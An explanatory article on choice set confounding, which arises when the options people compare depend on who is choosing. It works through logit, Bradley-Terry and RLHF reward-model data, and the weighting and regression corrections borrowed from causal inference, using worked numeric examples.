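# Choice set confounding: how the selection of the options people compare can bias learned preferences

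## How preferences are estimated from choices, and where the options come from

Preference learning means working out what people value from the choices they make. Transport planners use it to predict how many commuters would take a new rail line, online shops use it to rank products, and AI companies use it to train language models to give answers that people like. These uses all rely on similar data, which record a set of options and the one somebody picked. Researchers fit a statistical model to many such records, and the model gives each option a score for how much people want it.

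The record covers only the options on offer, though, and some process determined what those options were. A hotel site, for example, picks search results to suit the customer, and a language model writes both answers that a rater compares. In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) coined the term choice set confounding for the bias that can arise when the options and the preferences both depend on who is choosing.

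### One observation as three draws

Tomlinson and colleagues treat a single observation as three random draws. A chooser a is drawn from the population with probability P(a). The chooser then sees a set of options, called the choice set C, with probability P(C | a), and picks one option i from it with probability P(i | a, C). The probability of the whole observation is the product of these three probabilities.

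Suppose 40% of the people searching a hotel site are families. The site shows families a certain list of resorts 70% of the time, and families who see that list book the cheapest resort half the time. Then in 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 14% of all records, a family books the cheapest resort from that list.

Most analysis of choice data concerns only the last factor. The middle factor, P(C | a), describes the assignment mechanism, which is the process that decides which choice set a given chooser sees. That process may be a recommender system, geography (some pairs of cities have no rail service), or the chooser's own browsing in an online shop. An analyst typically has C and i, and perhaps a few covariates, which are recorded facts about the chooser such as age or the size of the travelling party. The data often contain nothing about how C came about.

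### Utility, the logit model and IIA

Choice models start from utility, a number for how much a chooser wants an option. Train (2003), in *Logit*, splits utility into a part that the researcher knows up to some parameters and a remainder that the researcher treats as random. The chooser takes the option with the highest total. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces this idea to the psychologist Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927, and gives two readings of it. Either one person draws new utilities at every choice, or an experimenter draws people at random from a population whose tastes differ from person to person but stay fixed. The two readings are formally equivalent, but the second requires that people be drawn at random, and a recommender system can violate that requirement.

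If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities take a simple form known as the logit model:

P(i | C) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), summing over every option j in C.

TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a teaching text on travel forecasting, gives the example of a commuter whose utilities are −0.5 for driving alone, −1.5 for sharing a ride and −3.0 for public transport. The exponentials of these utilities are 0.607, 0.223 and 0.050, which add up to 0.879. Dividing each exponential by the total gives probabilities of 0.690, 0.254 and 0.057. Adding 1 to all three utilities leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between utilities.

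The formula also implies that adding or removing other options does not change the relative odds of two options. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For example, the odds of driving alone rather than sharing a ride are exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1. If public transport shuts down, the two remaining probabilities become 0.731 and 0.269, and the odds are still 2.7 to 1. Luce originally derived the logit formula from IIA in 1959, without using random utility.

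IIA is convenient but sometimes wrong. TFResource gives the standard counterexample. Two-thirds of commuters drive and one-third take a blue bus, until a rival operator starts an identical service with red buses. We would expect the drivers to keep driving and the bus riders to split evenly, with one-sixth of commuters on each colour. But the logit model keeps the ratio of drivers to blue-bus riders at 2 to 1, so the predicted share of drivers falls to one half, even though the new buses differ only in colour.

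IIA can fail in more than one way. In McFadden's version of the example, half the population picks a pony and half picks a bicycle. When a second bicycle of another colour is added, the pony keeps its half and each bicycle gets a quarter, so the odds of choosing the pony over the first bicycle rise from 1:1 to 2:1. If half the people love ponies and the other half love bicycles, each person can still obey IIA, and the violation exists only in the aggregate. A context effect, by contrast, is a real change in a person's preference between two options caused by what else is in the choice set, as when a diner picks a medium-priced wine because a more expensive bottle is also on the list. A table of pooled choices can look the same in both cases.

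### Comparisons of two

Data for training language models usually come as pairs, and for a choice set of two the logit model becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here r is a score that serves as the utility, and σ is the logistic function. A response that scores one point higher than the other is preferred with probability σ(1) = 0.731, as in the example of the commuter left with only two ways to travel.

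The model is powerful because it can make predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. If A outscores B by 1 and B outscores C by 1.5, then A outscores C by 2.5 and should beat it with probability 0.924, even if no rater compared A with C. This is also why it matters where the pairs came from, since the prediction about A and C is reliable only if one set of scores fits all the comparisons, including the missing ones.

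### How a reward model is made

A reward model is fitted to comparisons like these and gives a score to a prompt and response. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three stages: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting preference data and fitting a reward model to them, and training the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

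The collection stage involves far more selecting than that outline suggests. A well-documented case is the public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, built at the chip company NVIDIA. They went through these steps:

1. They took prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations, sampling by language for some subsets and by topic and complexity for others. Users had already selected what to ask and, in one of the collections, which conversations to volunteer. The researchers then selected among those.
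2. Two different models out of a pool of 17 each wrote a response to the prompt. A language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called a policy. The two policies determine what a rater can compare, and an answer that neither is likely to write will hardly ever come up.
3. Automated and manual filters removed tasks with potentially unsafe prompts or responses. The content of the text decided what stayed.
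4. Between three and five annotators judged each pair, on a scale running from "much better" in one direction to "much better" in the other. More than 6,400 people took part, and here the raters went through a selection of their own: science tasks required a relevant degree, coding tasks required work experience in software, and multilingual tasks required fluency.
5. The team dropped any sample that an annotator had marked as having no valid response. It kept the three annotations that agreed most, and threw the sample out if even those lay more than two points apart. Pairs that averaged out to a tie stayed in the public release but played no part in training the reward models. All of these selections depended on the raters' answers.

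Developers use both people and language models as raters, although Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Fitting the reward model then means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the standard loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point below, the loss is 1.31, and the fitting procedure pushes the two scores towards the right order. This amounts to logistic regression on differences in score. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. Scores are therefore meaningful only for comparing responses to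 the same prompt.

In the last stage, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) formulates the usual objective with a regularization term that keeps the policy close to a reference model. Selection occurs here too, because the changing policy determines which responses the reward model scores, and raters compared none of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation, whose score represents whatever the raters were responding to in the texts sampled for them. How well that score generalizes beyond those texts depends partly on how the choice sets were selected.

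### The vocabulary of cause and effect

Medical researchers have long dealt with a similar problem. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, half have a mild form of an illness and half have a severe form. A drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 40% to 50% in severe ones. Doctors give the drug to 80 of the severe patients and only 20 of the mild ones. Of the 100 people who take it, 40 + 18 = 58 recover. Of the 100 who don't, 8 + 64 = 72 recover. Simply comparing these two totals would wrongly suggest that the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 14 percentage points.

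Severity is the confounder because it affects both who gets the drug and how they fare. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and nobody can observe both. The propensity is the probability that a patient receives the drug, here 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones. Comparing patients of the same severity recovers the true 10 points under two conditions. The first, ignorability, requires that among patients with the same recorded covariates, who gets the drug is independent of their potential outcomes. It fails if the doctors were also reacting to something missing from the charts, and this can't be ruled out from the data alone. The second, positivity or overlap, requires that every kind of patient has some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it. If the doctors had treated all the severe cases, there would be no untreated severe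 patients to compare them with.

Tomlinson and colleagues apply this to choices by treating the choice set as the treatment, the chooser as the patient and the option picked as the outcome. A chooser's potential outcomes are the picks they would make from each possible choice set, and the data usually contain only one of these picks. The propensity becomes P(C | a), the probability that chooser a sees choice set C. Most choosers appear in a dataset only once, so an analyst has to estimate this probability from covariates, as the probability that someone with the chooser's recorded characteristics sees that set.

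Ignorability has two versions here. The covariates may capture everything about the chooser that affects which options are shown, or everything about the chooser that affects the choice made. An analyst with the same customer data that a recommender system uses could reasonably claim the first version. The second is usually harder to defend because the covariates must fully describe people's tastes. Positivity means that every kind of chooser had some chance of seeing every choice set.

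For language models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take the prompt and its two responses together as the treatment and the rater's label as the outcome. Positivity cannot hold literally in this setting, because the possible texts are practically endless and often at most one person labels any given pair. They therefore assume that a limited number of underlying features, such as length or correctness, account for what raters value, and they require overlap only in those features.

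### Three kinds of selection

Each selecting step in a dataset can depend on the chooser, on the content of the options, or on the answer.

Selection by chooser means that P(C | a) differs from one person to the next. When preferences differ along with it, this is confounding in the strict sense, as when doctors give the drug to sicker patients. Recommender systems select options this way on purpose, but it can also happen by accident in a carefully built dataset. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, one company supplied the annotators for the multilingual pairs and another supplied the annotators for the rest. The multilingual labels cluster near a tie, while the others cluster around clear preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving a smaller gap between good and bad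 answers. Because neither group of annotators labeled both kinds of pairs, we can't tell from the labels which explanation is right.

Selection by content leaves P(C | a) the same for every chooser but makes some choice sets more common than others. A safety filter works this way if it applies equally to everyone's pairs, and so does drawing responses from one pool of models instead of another. This kind of selection changes the comparison distribution, which is how often choosers see each pair of options, whichever option they choose.

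Selection by answer acts after the third draw, when the option picked affects whether the record enters the data. McFadden discusses surveys that find people at the place of choice, such as interviews with commuters on board. In a town where 90% of commuters drive and 10% take the bus, a surveyor who interviews 50 drivers and 50 bus riders will find the two options equally popular, though the true odds are 9 to 1. McFadden notes that the ordinary fitting method is generally inconsistent on such samples, meaning that its estimates don't converge to the true values however large the sample grows.

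These kinds of selection affect a fitted model differently, and a correction designed for one may do nothing for another. A single step in a real pipeline can also involve more than one kind. For example, dropping pairs on which raters disagree is selection by answer, but it also changes the mix of content that remains, because raters probably disagree more about poetry than about arithmetic.

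## The view that the options shown are a confounder

Tomlinson and colleagues hold that a choice model can be seriously wrong when the options shown depend on who is choosing. If people with different tastes see different options, a model fitted to their pooled choices may reflect who saw each set as much as what people want. Recommender systems are the obvious case, but something similar can happen in chatbot data when users write their own prompts.

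### When the observed shares are right

An analyst who tabulates the choices made from a set C gets P(i | C), the share of the people shown C who picked option i. The analyst usually wants the share of the whole population that would pick i if everyone saw C. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the two shares are equal if every chooser has the same chance of seeing C, or if every chooser has the same probability of picking i from it.

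The proof takes a few lines. Let P(a | C) be the probability that someone who saw C is chooser a. The observed share is then

P(i | C) = Σₐ P(a | C) · P(i | a, C),

and the population average is

Eₐ[P(i | a, C)] = Σₐ P(a) · P(i | a, C).

The two sums differ only in their weights. By Bayes' rule, P(a | C) = P(a) · P(C | a) / P(C). If every chooser has the same chance of seeing C, then P(C | a) = P(C), so the weights match and the sums are equal. If every chooser has the same probability of picking i, that probability factors out of both sums. The weights in each sum add up to 1, so the sums are again equal.

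When both conditions fail, the shares can differ, though they don't have to. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives the size of the gap:

P(i | C) − Eₐ[P(i | a, C)] = Covₐ(P(C | a), P(i | a, C)) / P(C).

The covariance is positive when people who are more likely to see C are also more likely to pick i from it. A good recommender system shows people options they are likely to pick, so those options will look more popular than they would if everyone saw them. The covariance is zero if a website shows a longer list to everyone whose surname begins with a letter from A to M, provided surnames have nothing to do with taste. The observed shares are then right, even though the choice sets depend on the chooser and tastes may vary widely.

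### Cats, dogs and fish

Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which 1,600 people choose a pet. Of these, 400 are cat people, who pick a dog over a cat a quarter of the time, and 1,200 are dog people, who pick the dog three-quarters of the time. Some people can also choose a fish, but nobody wants one, and having it as an option doesn't affect how people choose between cats and dogs. Three-quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three-quarters of the dog people see all three animals.

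| | Saw cat and dog | Picked the dog | Saw cat, dog and fish | Picked the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat people (400) | 300 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| Dog people (1,200) | 300 | 225 | 900 | 675 |
| Everyone (1,600) | 600 | 300 (50%) | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

In the pooled data, the dog's share rises from 50% to 70% when a fish is on offer. If all 1,600 people saw the same set, 100 cat people and 900 dog people would pick the dog, which is 62.5%, with or without the fish. Both observed shares are therefore wrong, and so is the apparent effect of the fish. The shares differ because the audiences differ. Cat people make up half of those who saw two animals and only a tenth of those who saw three.

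The harm from this depends on the model. A plain logit model has one score per animal, so it cannot represent an effect of the fish on the dog. Fitted to all 1,600 records, it happens to give the right answer here, because 1,000 people picked the dog and 600 picked the cat. More flexible models do worse. In the context-dependent random utility model, for example, each option can raise or lower the utility of every other option. To match the table, the fish would have to raise the dog's utility by 0.85 more than the cat's, since exp(0.85) is about 7/3, the odds of picking the dog when the fish is there. Researchers built such models to detect context effects, but the effect estimated here would not be real.

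### Regularity

The pet data also violate regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), a paper about which products a shop should carry, notes that researchers commonly view regularity as the weakest form of rational choice.

A single logit chooser always satisfies regularity. Adding an option increases the denominator of the logit formula without changing the numerators of the existing options, so each of them becomes less likely. A mixture of logits, meaning a population of several types in fixed proportions, satisfies regularity too. Suppose that instead of the fish we add a parrot, which cat people like as much as a dog and dog people like as much as a cat. The dog's probability falls from 1/4 to 1/5 among cat people and from 3/4 to 3/5 among dog people. If the population stays at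 a quarter cat people and three-quarters dog people, the average falls from 62.5% to 50%. It would fall for any fixed proportions, because the dog's probability falls in both groups. The fish example breaks regularity because the proportions change with the choice set.

This makes regularity more useful than IIA for diagnosing a dataset. Differences in taste alone can violate IIA, as with the ponies and bicycles, but not regularity. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) points out that no random utility model can violate regularity. If a large dataset violates it by more than chance would explain, either the options influence each other or different people saw different sets. Tomlinson and colleagues found such violations in travel surveys from San Francisco.

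Psychologists do have evidence of real violations, such as the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior product makes a similar but better one more attractive. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, shows how a food-delivery app could produce the same pattern without any decoy effect. Suppose the app has 1,000 users, half of whom prefer a sushi restaurant and half a pizzeria. It adds an expensive second sushi restaurant, which nobody orders from, to the feeds of 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Of the 500 users who see only the original two restaurants, 50 order from the first sushi restaurant. Of the 500 who see all three, 450 do. The first sushi restaurant's share is therefore 10% in one group and 90% in the other, although every user has a fixed ranking and adding the second one changed nobody's choice.

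### Any pattern is possible

Tomlinson and colleagues also prove that choice set confounding can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even if every chooser follows a logit model and so obeys IIA. They start with any table that has one row for each choice set, giving the probability of each option. For each set, they define a type of chooser whose utilities reproduce that row, and they show that type only that set. The pooled data then match the table exactly. Seven types are enough for three options, which form seven non-empty sets, but 20 options could require 1,048,575 types.

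The result also applies to pairwise comparisons. Suppose that in the data, 90% of people pick tea over coffee, 90% pick coffee over water and 90% pick water over tea. No Bradley-Terry model can fit this cycle, and neither can any fixed mixture of people with consistent rankings. Each ranking matches at most two of the three majorities, so the three percentages could add up to at most 200%, but here they add up to 270%. Three groups of people, none with circular tastes, could still produce the cycle if each group saw a different pair. The group that sees only tea and coffee would give tea a utility 2.2 points higher, and each of the other groups would favor the more popular option in its pair by the same amount.

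An analyst who has no information about the choosers therefore cannot tell whether a violation of IIA comes from a context effect or from confounding. The theorem establishes only what is possible, and its proof uses an extreme construction in which each type of chooser sees exactly one choice set, so there is no overlap. A real recommender system would rarely sort people so perfectly. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that confounding is the more likely explanation in any particular dataset.

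Wang proves a similar result for people with fixed rankings and no randomness, and argues that much of the theory of choice implicitly assumes that choice sets are assigned at random, as in a randomized trial. Economists test whether people are rational by comparing choices across sets, which assumes that the same kinds of people faced each set. Without that assumption, every dataset is consistent with rational choosers, so the tests cannot show that people are irrational.

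An analyst who knows how many people saw each set can still narrow down the answer. In the delivery example, everyone who ordered from the first sushi place had turned down the pizzeria, since both restaurants were in every feed. That makes 50 + 450 = 500 people, so exactly half the population would choose sushi from the original feed. From the longer feed, at least the 450 who ordered from the first sushi place would choose it. The other 50 might have preferred the newcomer if they had seen it, so the true share is between 45% and 50%. The same reasoning puts the dog's share at exactly 62.5% without the fish and between 43.75% and 62.5% with it, which rules out the observed 70% as the true share. These calculations assume that each person has a ranking that the choice set doesn't alter, so they can't be used to test for context effects.

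### Why held-out accuracy is no defence

Developers usually test a model by fitting it to some of the records and checking its predictions on the rest. A model with context effects can do better on this test even if the effects aren't real, because a random split gives the test records the same assignment mechanism as the training records. If fish were shown mostly to dog people in the training records, they were shown mostly to dog people in the test records too, and a model that treats the fish as a sign of a dog person will predict well on both.

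The pet example shows how large the reversal can be. One model predicts that the dog's share is 50% without the fish and 70% with it, and a second always predicts 62.5%. We score them with the loss used for reward models, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. On new records from the same source, the first model has an average loss of 0.642 and the second 0.662, so the wrong model scores better. If a coin toss instead decides who sees the fish, the first model's loss rises to 0.684 and the second's stays at 0.662.

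Tomlinson and colleagues ran a larger version of this test with simulated choosers and 20 items. They gave the choosers different tastes and real context effects, and made each item more likely to appear in a person's choice set if it suited that person. They trained several models on these data and tested them on held-out records from the same process and on choice sets drawn uniformly at random. As they strengthened the link between tastes and choice sets, three of the models got better on the first test and worse on the second. One of those three used the choosers' characteristics but had no terms for context effects. A fourth model, with both the characteristics and the correct form, continued to predict well on the random sets. Simulations like this show that the failure can happen, but its size depends on settings the researchers chose.

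The same problem arises when companies compare recommender systems using old logs. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021) argue in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* that such a test partly measures how closely a new system resembles the one that produced the log.

### Forerunners in recommender systems

Recommender system researchers encountered a related problem earlier, in ratings data. Most ratings are missing because nobody rates every song or film, and the standard methods assumed they were missing at random. Roughly, this means that whether a rating is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been.

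*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) tested this assumption on Yahoo's online radio service. The researchers asked users to rate ten songs drawn at random and compared these ratings with those the same users had given in normal use. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. In the study's survey, 65% of users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. From a small group of users, the researchers estimated that a song had a 22.5% chance of getting a recorded rating if the user would give it five stars, and a 1.4% chance if the user would give it one.

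They then trained two models on the ordinary ratings and tested them on the random songs. A model that ignored the missing ratings was off by 1.21 stars on average, while one that used the estimated chances was off by 0.71. Making the first model more complex improved its fit to the training data but slightly worsened its predictions for the random songs. The better result depended on having some random ratings to estimate the chances from. When the researchers had the model learn those chances along with everything else, it lost much of its advantage.

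In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) explicitly compared recommending an item to giving a patient a drug. To show how missing ratings can mislead, they took film data in which they knew every rating and hid about 95% of them, mostly the low ones. One set of predictions gave five stars to films that deserved one, and another gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four. The average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars across all the ratings, but appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173 on the visible ones, so the worse predictions looked better. To correct for this, they used inverse probability weighting, which weights each rating by one over its propensity. In tests on randomly chosen items, this cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99 for Yahoo's songs, but only from 1.20 to 1.09 for coats in a simulated online shop.

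Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, describe how confounding can arise even when a company knows what information its recommender system uses. In their simulation, a system picks recommendations using two facts about each user. The engineers then simplify it by fitting a new model to the latest log using only one of those facts. The new model is confounded, and the click rate drops. A day later the click rate recovers, because the newest log comes from recommendations that used only the one fact. Leaving out a fact that influences clicks does no harm if it played no part in deciding what people saw, which restates the first of Tomlinson and colleagues' two conditions.

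Choices pose two difficulties that ratings don't. Schnabel and colleagues need only one propensity for each user and item, because a rating concerns a single item. A choice requires a propensity for the whole set of options, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of items. A choice also depends on the other options, since people may pick something because they love it or because the others were worse.

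Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024), in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, measured the effect of competition between options in an online experiment where participants chose among four educational courses at a time. The researchers assembled datasets that differed only in how often certain courses appeared, or in whether those courses appeared beside popular or unpopular ones. In ordinary recommender models, showing a course more often raised its estimated rank by up to 17 places out of 50, and changing the courses shown beside it shifted its rank by 8 to 10 places. Only models that accounted for the whole choice set removed the bias caused by competing courses without losing accuracy.

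In that experiment, though, the researchers assigned the choice sets without regard to anyone's tastes, so all choosers had the same chance of seeing a given set. A model that accounted for the competition among options could therefore recover what people wanted. If tastes had influenced the sets, the model could not have determined from the four courses on the screen what kind of person was looking at them.

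## Corrections borrowed from causal inference

Facts about the choosers, such as their ages, home towns or past purchases, can fill that gap by letting an analyst use two standard tools of causal inference. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) uses these covariates to correct for who saw which options, and regression uses them to describe how preferences differ between people. Tomlinson and colleagues adapted both tools to choice data, proved when each one works, and combined them.

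### Weighting by the chance of seeing a set

IPW gives a record more weight if the person was unlikely to see the set they saw. In the pet example, 600 people saw only a cat and a dog. Half of them were cat people, who had a 3/4 chance of seeing that set, and half were dog people, who had a 1/4 chance. Dividing 1 by these chances gives weights of 4/3 and 4. The 300 cat people now count as 400 and the 300 dog people as 1,200, which are their numbers in the whole population. The 75 cat people who picked the dog count as 100, and the 225 dog people who picked it count as 900. The dog's weighted share is therefore 1,000 out of 1,600, or 62.5%, which is the true share.

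Among the people who also saw the fish, the weights are reversed, and the dog's share is again 5/8, so the apparent effect of the fish disappears.

To fit a choice model, the analyst applies the same weights to the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the recorded choices. The weighted version is

ℓ(θ) = Σ log P_θ(i | x, C) / (N · P(C | x)), summing over all records.

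x stands for the chooser's covariates, θ for the model's parameters and N for the number of distinct choice sets in the data. In the pet example N is 2, so it halves every weight, which rescales the sum without changing which θ fits best.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove (Theorem 4) that this weighted log-likelihood equals, in expectation, the ordinary log-likelihood of a dataset in which each chooser's set was drawn uniformly at random from the N sets. The theorem assumes positivity, correct propensities and choice set ignorability, which means that P(C | a) = P(C | x). Once we know the chooser's covariates x, also knowing their identity a doesn't help predict which set C they would see.

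The proof is short. The expected contribution of one record is

Σₐ P(a) Σ_C P(C | a) Σᵢ P(i | a, C) · log P_θ(i | x, C) / (N · P(C | x)).

Under choice set ignorability, P(C | a) in the numerator cancels P(C | x) in the denominator, leaving each set with a factor of 1/N, its probability under uniform random assignment. Positivity is necessary because a set that some people could never see contributes no term for them, and weighting can't restore that term.

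The argument holds for every value of θ, so it applies even if the choice model is wrong, but weighting doesn't correct the model. A plain logit model fitted to the weighted pet data puts the dog's utility 0.51 above the cat's (exp(0.51) ≈ 5/3), whereas the true difference is −1.10 for cat people and +1.10 for dog people. IPW gives the analyst what a randomized experiment would have given, but in either case a model with one utility per animal yields only a summary of a mixed population.

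The same weights can correct a held-out test. On the confounded pet records, the model with the false fish effect had a lower loss than the model that always predicts 62.5%, even though the second model is better. If we weight the test records, the first model's loss becomes 0.684 and the second's becomes 0.662, the same losses they had when a coin toss decided who saw the fish.

Weighting makes the estimates noisier. With weights of 4/3 and 4, the 600 records carry about as much information as 480 equally weighted ones, a modest loss. But if dog people had only a 1% chance of seeing the two-animal set, about 12 of them would see it, and those 12 would have to represent all 1,200.

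### Estimating the chance of a whole set

The correction requires P(C | x), the probability that a person with characteristics x sees choice set C. A company that logs its recommender's random choices may know this probability exactly, but most analysts have to estimate it. In a drug study, the analyst only has to estimate the probability that each patient gets the drug. Choice sets are harder because 20 items can form over a million of them. Most of those sets never appear in a dataset of 10,000 records, so analysts can't estimate the probabilities by counting how often each kind of person saw each set.

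Tomlinson and colleagues use two shortcuts. The first is to fit a separate logistic regression for each item, predicting from the covariates whether that item appears. A set's propensity is then the product of the probabilities that each of its items appears and that each other item doesn't. This works perfectly in the pet example, because the cat and the dog always appear and only the fish varies.

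Estimating a choice set's propensity by multiplying the probabilities for each item works badly when items come in bundles. Suppose a delivery app shows either two sushi restaurants or two pizzerias, each half the time. Each of the four restaurants appears half the time, so the product gives each pair a propensity of 1/16, but the true propensity is 1/2. Small errors also compound. If each of 20 factors is 10% too low, the product is only 12% of what it should be, and the weight is more than eight times too large.

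The other shortcut summarizes a set by the average features of its items, such as the mean price and star rating of the hotels on a list. A model predicts these averages from the chooser's covariates, assuming that the actual averages follow a Gaussian distribution around the prediction. The height of the Gaussian curve at the actual averages replaces the propensity. This height is a density rather than a probability, but it can still capture what matters most, which is how much likelier one person was than another to see the same set, if people's lists differ only in their averages. A list of hotels that all cost $150 has the same average price as a list split evenly between $50 and $250, so the method misses any confounding that depends on the spread.

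### Describing the chooser instead

Regression makes utility depend on the chooser, so it doesn't require propensities. For the pets, let d be 1 for dog people and 0 for cat people. A logit model in which the dog's utility exceeds the cat's by −1.10 + 2.20d matches all four groups in the unweighted data. It needs no fish effect, because within each type of person the dog's share is the same with and without the fish.

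Theorem 6 gives two conditions under which this method recovers the true choice probabilities when the model is fitted by maximum likelihood, however the choice sets came about. The model must have the right form, and preference ignorability must hold, meaning that P(i | a, C) = P(i | x, C). In other words, two people with the same covariates have the same chance of picking each option from a given set.

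To see why, take the logarithm of the probability of one record. The product of three draws becomes a sum:

log P(a) + log P(C | a) + log P_θ(i | x, C).

Only the last term contains θ, so the assignment mechanism need not be modeled to fit θ. Among people who share the same covariates and saw the same set, the expected log-likelihood is highest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If the model can match the true probabilities in every group, maximizing the expected log-likelihood therefore recovers them, however large or small the recommender made each group.

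Unlike IPW, this gives the analyst a prediction for each kind of person. To get the correct prediction for the whole population, the analyst predicts each person's choice and averages the predictions, which gives 62.5% for the dog. Averaging the utilities first and then applying the logistic function incorrectly gives 63.4%. Gabriel, Sachs and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse probability of treatment weighting with generalized linear outcome models*, make the same point about logistic regression in medicine, where a treatment's coefficient generally doesn't equal its effect in the whole population.

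### Which assumption is easier to believe

Choice set ignorability is easier to believe when a known algorithm chose the options, because an analyst can use the same customer data that the algorithm had when it chose them. A few clicks and a postcode rarely explain a person's tastes well enough for preference ignorability to hold.

Preference ignorability becomes relatively more plausible when people browse for themselves. A shopper's choice set then depends on their tastes, but also on their patience, their habits and the links they happened to follow. Choice set ignorability requires the covariates to account for every trait that shapes browsing, whereas preference ignorability requires them to account only for tastes, however the shopper reached the page.

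That makes it the less demanding condition here, but it may still fail. Someone planning a beach holiday browses beach hotels and then books one. The plan affects both the choice set and the choice, but age and income don't reveal it. An analyst who has only age and income can't rely on either condition.

### Using both at once

Tomlinson and colleagues combine the corrections by putting the covariates into the utility and fitting the resulting model to the weighted log-likelihood, which they say keeps whichever guarantee applies. If choice set ignorability holds and the propensities are correct, the fit is the one random assignment would have produced, even if the covariates miss part of people's tastes. If preference ignorability holds and the model has the right form, the fit recovers the true choice probabilities, even if the propensities are wrong. Wrong weights don't prevent this because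 they depend only on x and C, so they change how much each group of observations with the same x and C counts, but not which probabilities fit that group best.

Statisticians call an estimator doubly robust if it needs only one of two models to be correct. The classical version, which Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace back to survey research in the 1970s, works differently. It targets a single average and corrects a model's prediction by adding a weighted residual. For the share of people who would pick option i from set C, it becomes

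(1/n) Σ m(x) + (1/n) Σ (y − m(x)) / P(C | x).

The first sum is over all n people, and m(x) is the model's predicted chance that someone with covariates x would pick i from C. The second sum is over only the people who saw C, and y is 1 if the person picked i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model wrongly predicts that everyone picks the dog half the time. Of the 300 cat people who saw two animals, 75 picked the dog, 75 fewer than predicted. Multiplying by a weight of 4/3 gives −100. Of the 300 dog people, 225 picked the dog, 75 more than predicted, and multiplying by a weight of 4 gives +300. The correction is therefore 200/1,600, or 12.5 points, and adding it to 50% gives the true 62.5%. If the predictions are correct instead, the residuals in each group add up to zero, so wrong propensities don't bias the estimate. If the model predicts 50% for everyone and the analyst also sets every propensity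 to 1/2, the two groups' residuals cancel and the estimate stays at 50%.

The two methods can give different answers even when the propensities are exactly right. Suppose, in McFadden's example of ponies and bicycles, that a coin toss decides whether each child is offered a pony and one bicycle or a pony and two bicycles. Half the children pick the pony in either case. A logit model with one utility per toy can't fit both sets exactly, and its best fit gives the pony 57% when there is one bicycle and 43% when there are two. Weighting doesn't change this, since the sets are already random, but adding the average residual for each set corrects both predictions to 50%.

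Gabriel and colleagues show that weighting a logistic regression does achieve double robustness in medicine, provided the analyst averages the predictions over the population. Their regression includes a treatment term, so fitting it makes the weighted residuals add up to zero separately among the treated and the untreated. The equivalent for choices would be separate utilities for each choice set. Ordinary choice models don't have these, because they are meant for applying preferences estimated from some sets to others. Their residuals therefore balance across all the sets together, but not within each one.

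Gabriel and colleagues also warn that weighting an adjusted model doesn't always make it doubly robust. When they replaced the logistic link with a logarithmic one, the estimated effect was off by about a third despite correct weights. In another simulation with two confounders, they adjusted for one through the weights and for the other in the regression. The estimates were biased, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 70.5% of the time. At least one of the two models therefore has to account for all the confounding. An analyst can't, for example, adjust for a shopper's age only in the weights and for their income only in the utilities.

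Kang and Schafer tested what happens when both models are slightly wrong. They simulated a population with a mean outcome of 210, in which about half the outcomes were missing. Four covariates determined both the outcomes and which ones were missing, but the analyst saw only distorted versions of them. The resulting models looked reasonable, and their predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models. The table gives the root mean square error over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each.

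| Method | Both models right | Only propensities right | Only outcome model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPW alone | 1.81 | 1.81 | 12.10 | 12.10 |
| Regression alone | 1.17 | 1.72 | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| Regression plus weighted residual | 1.17 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 157.21 |
| Weighted regression | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 3.33 |

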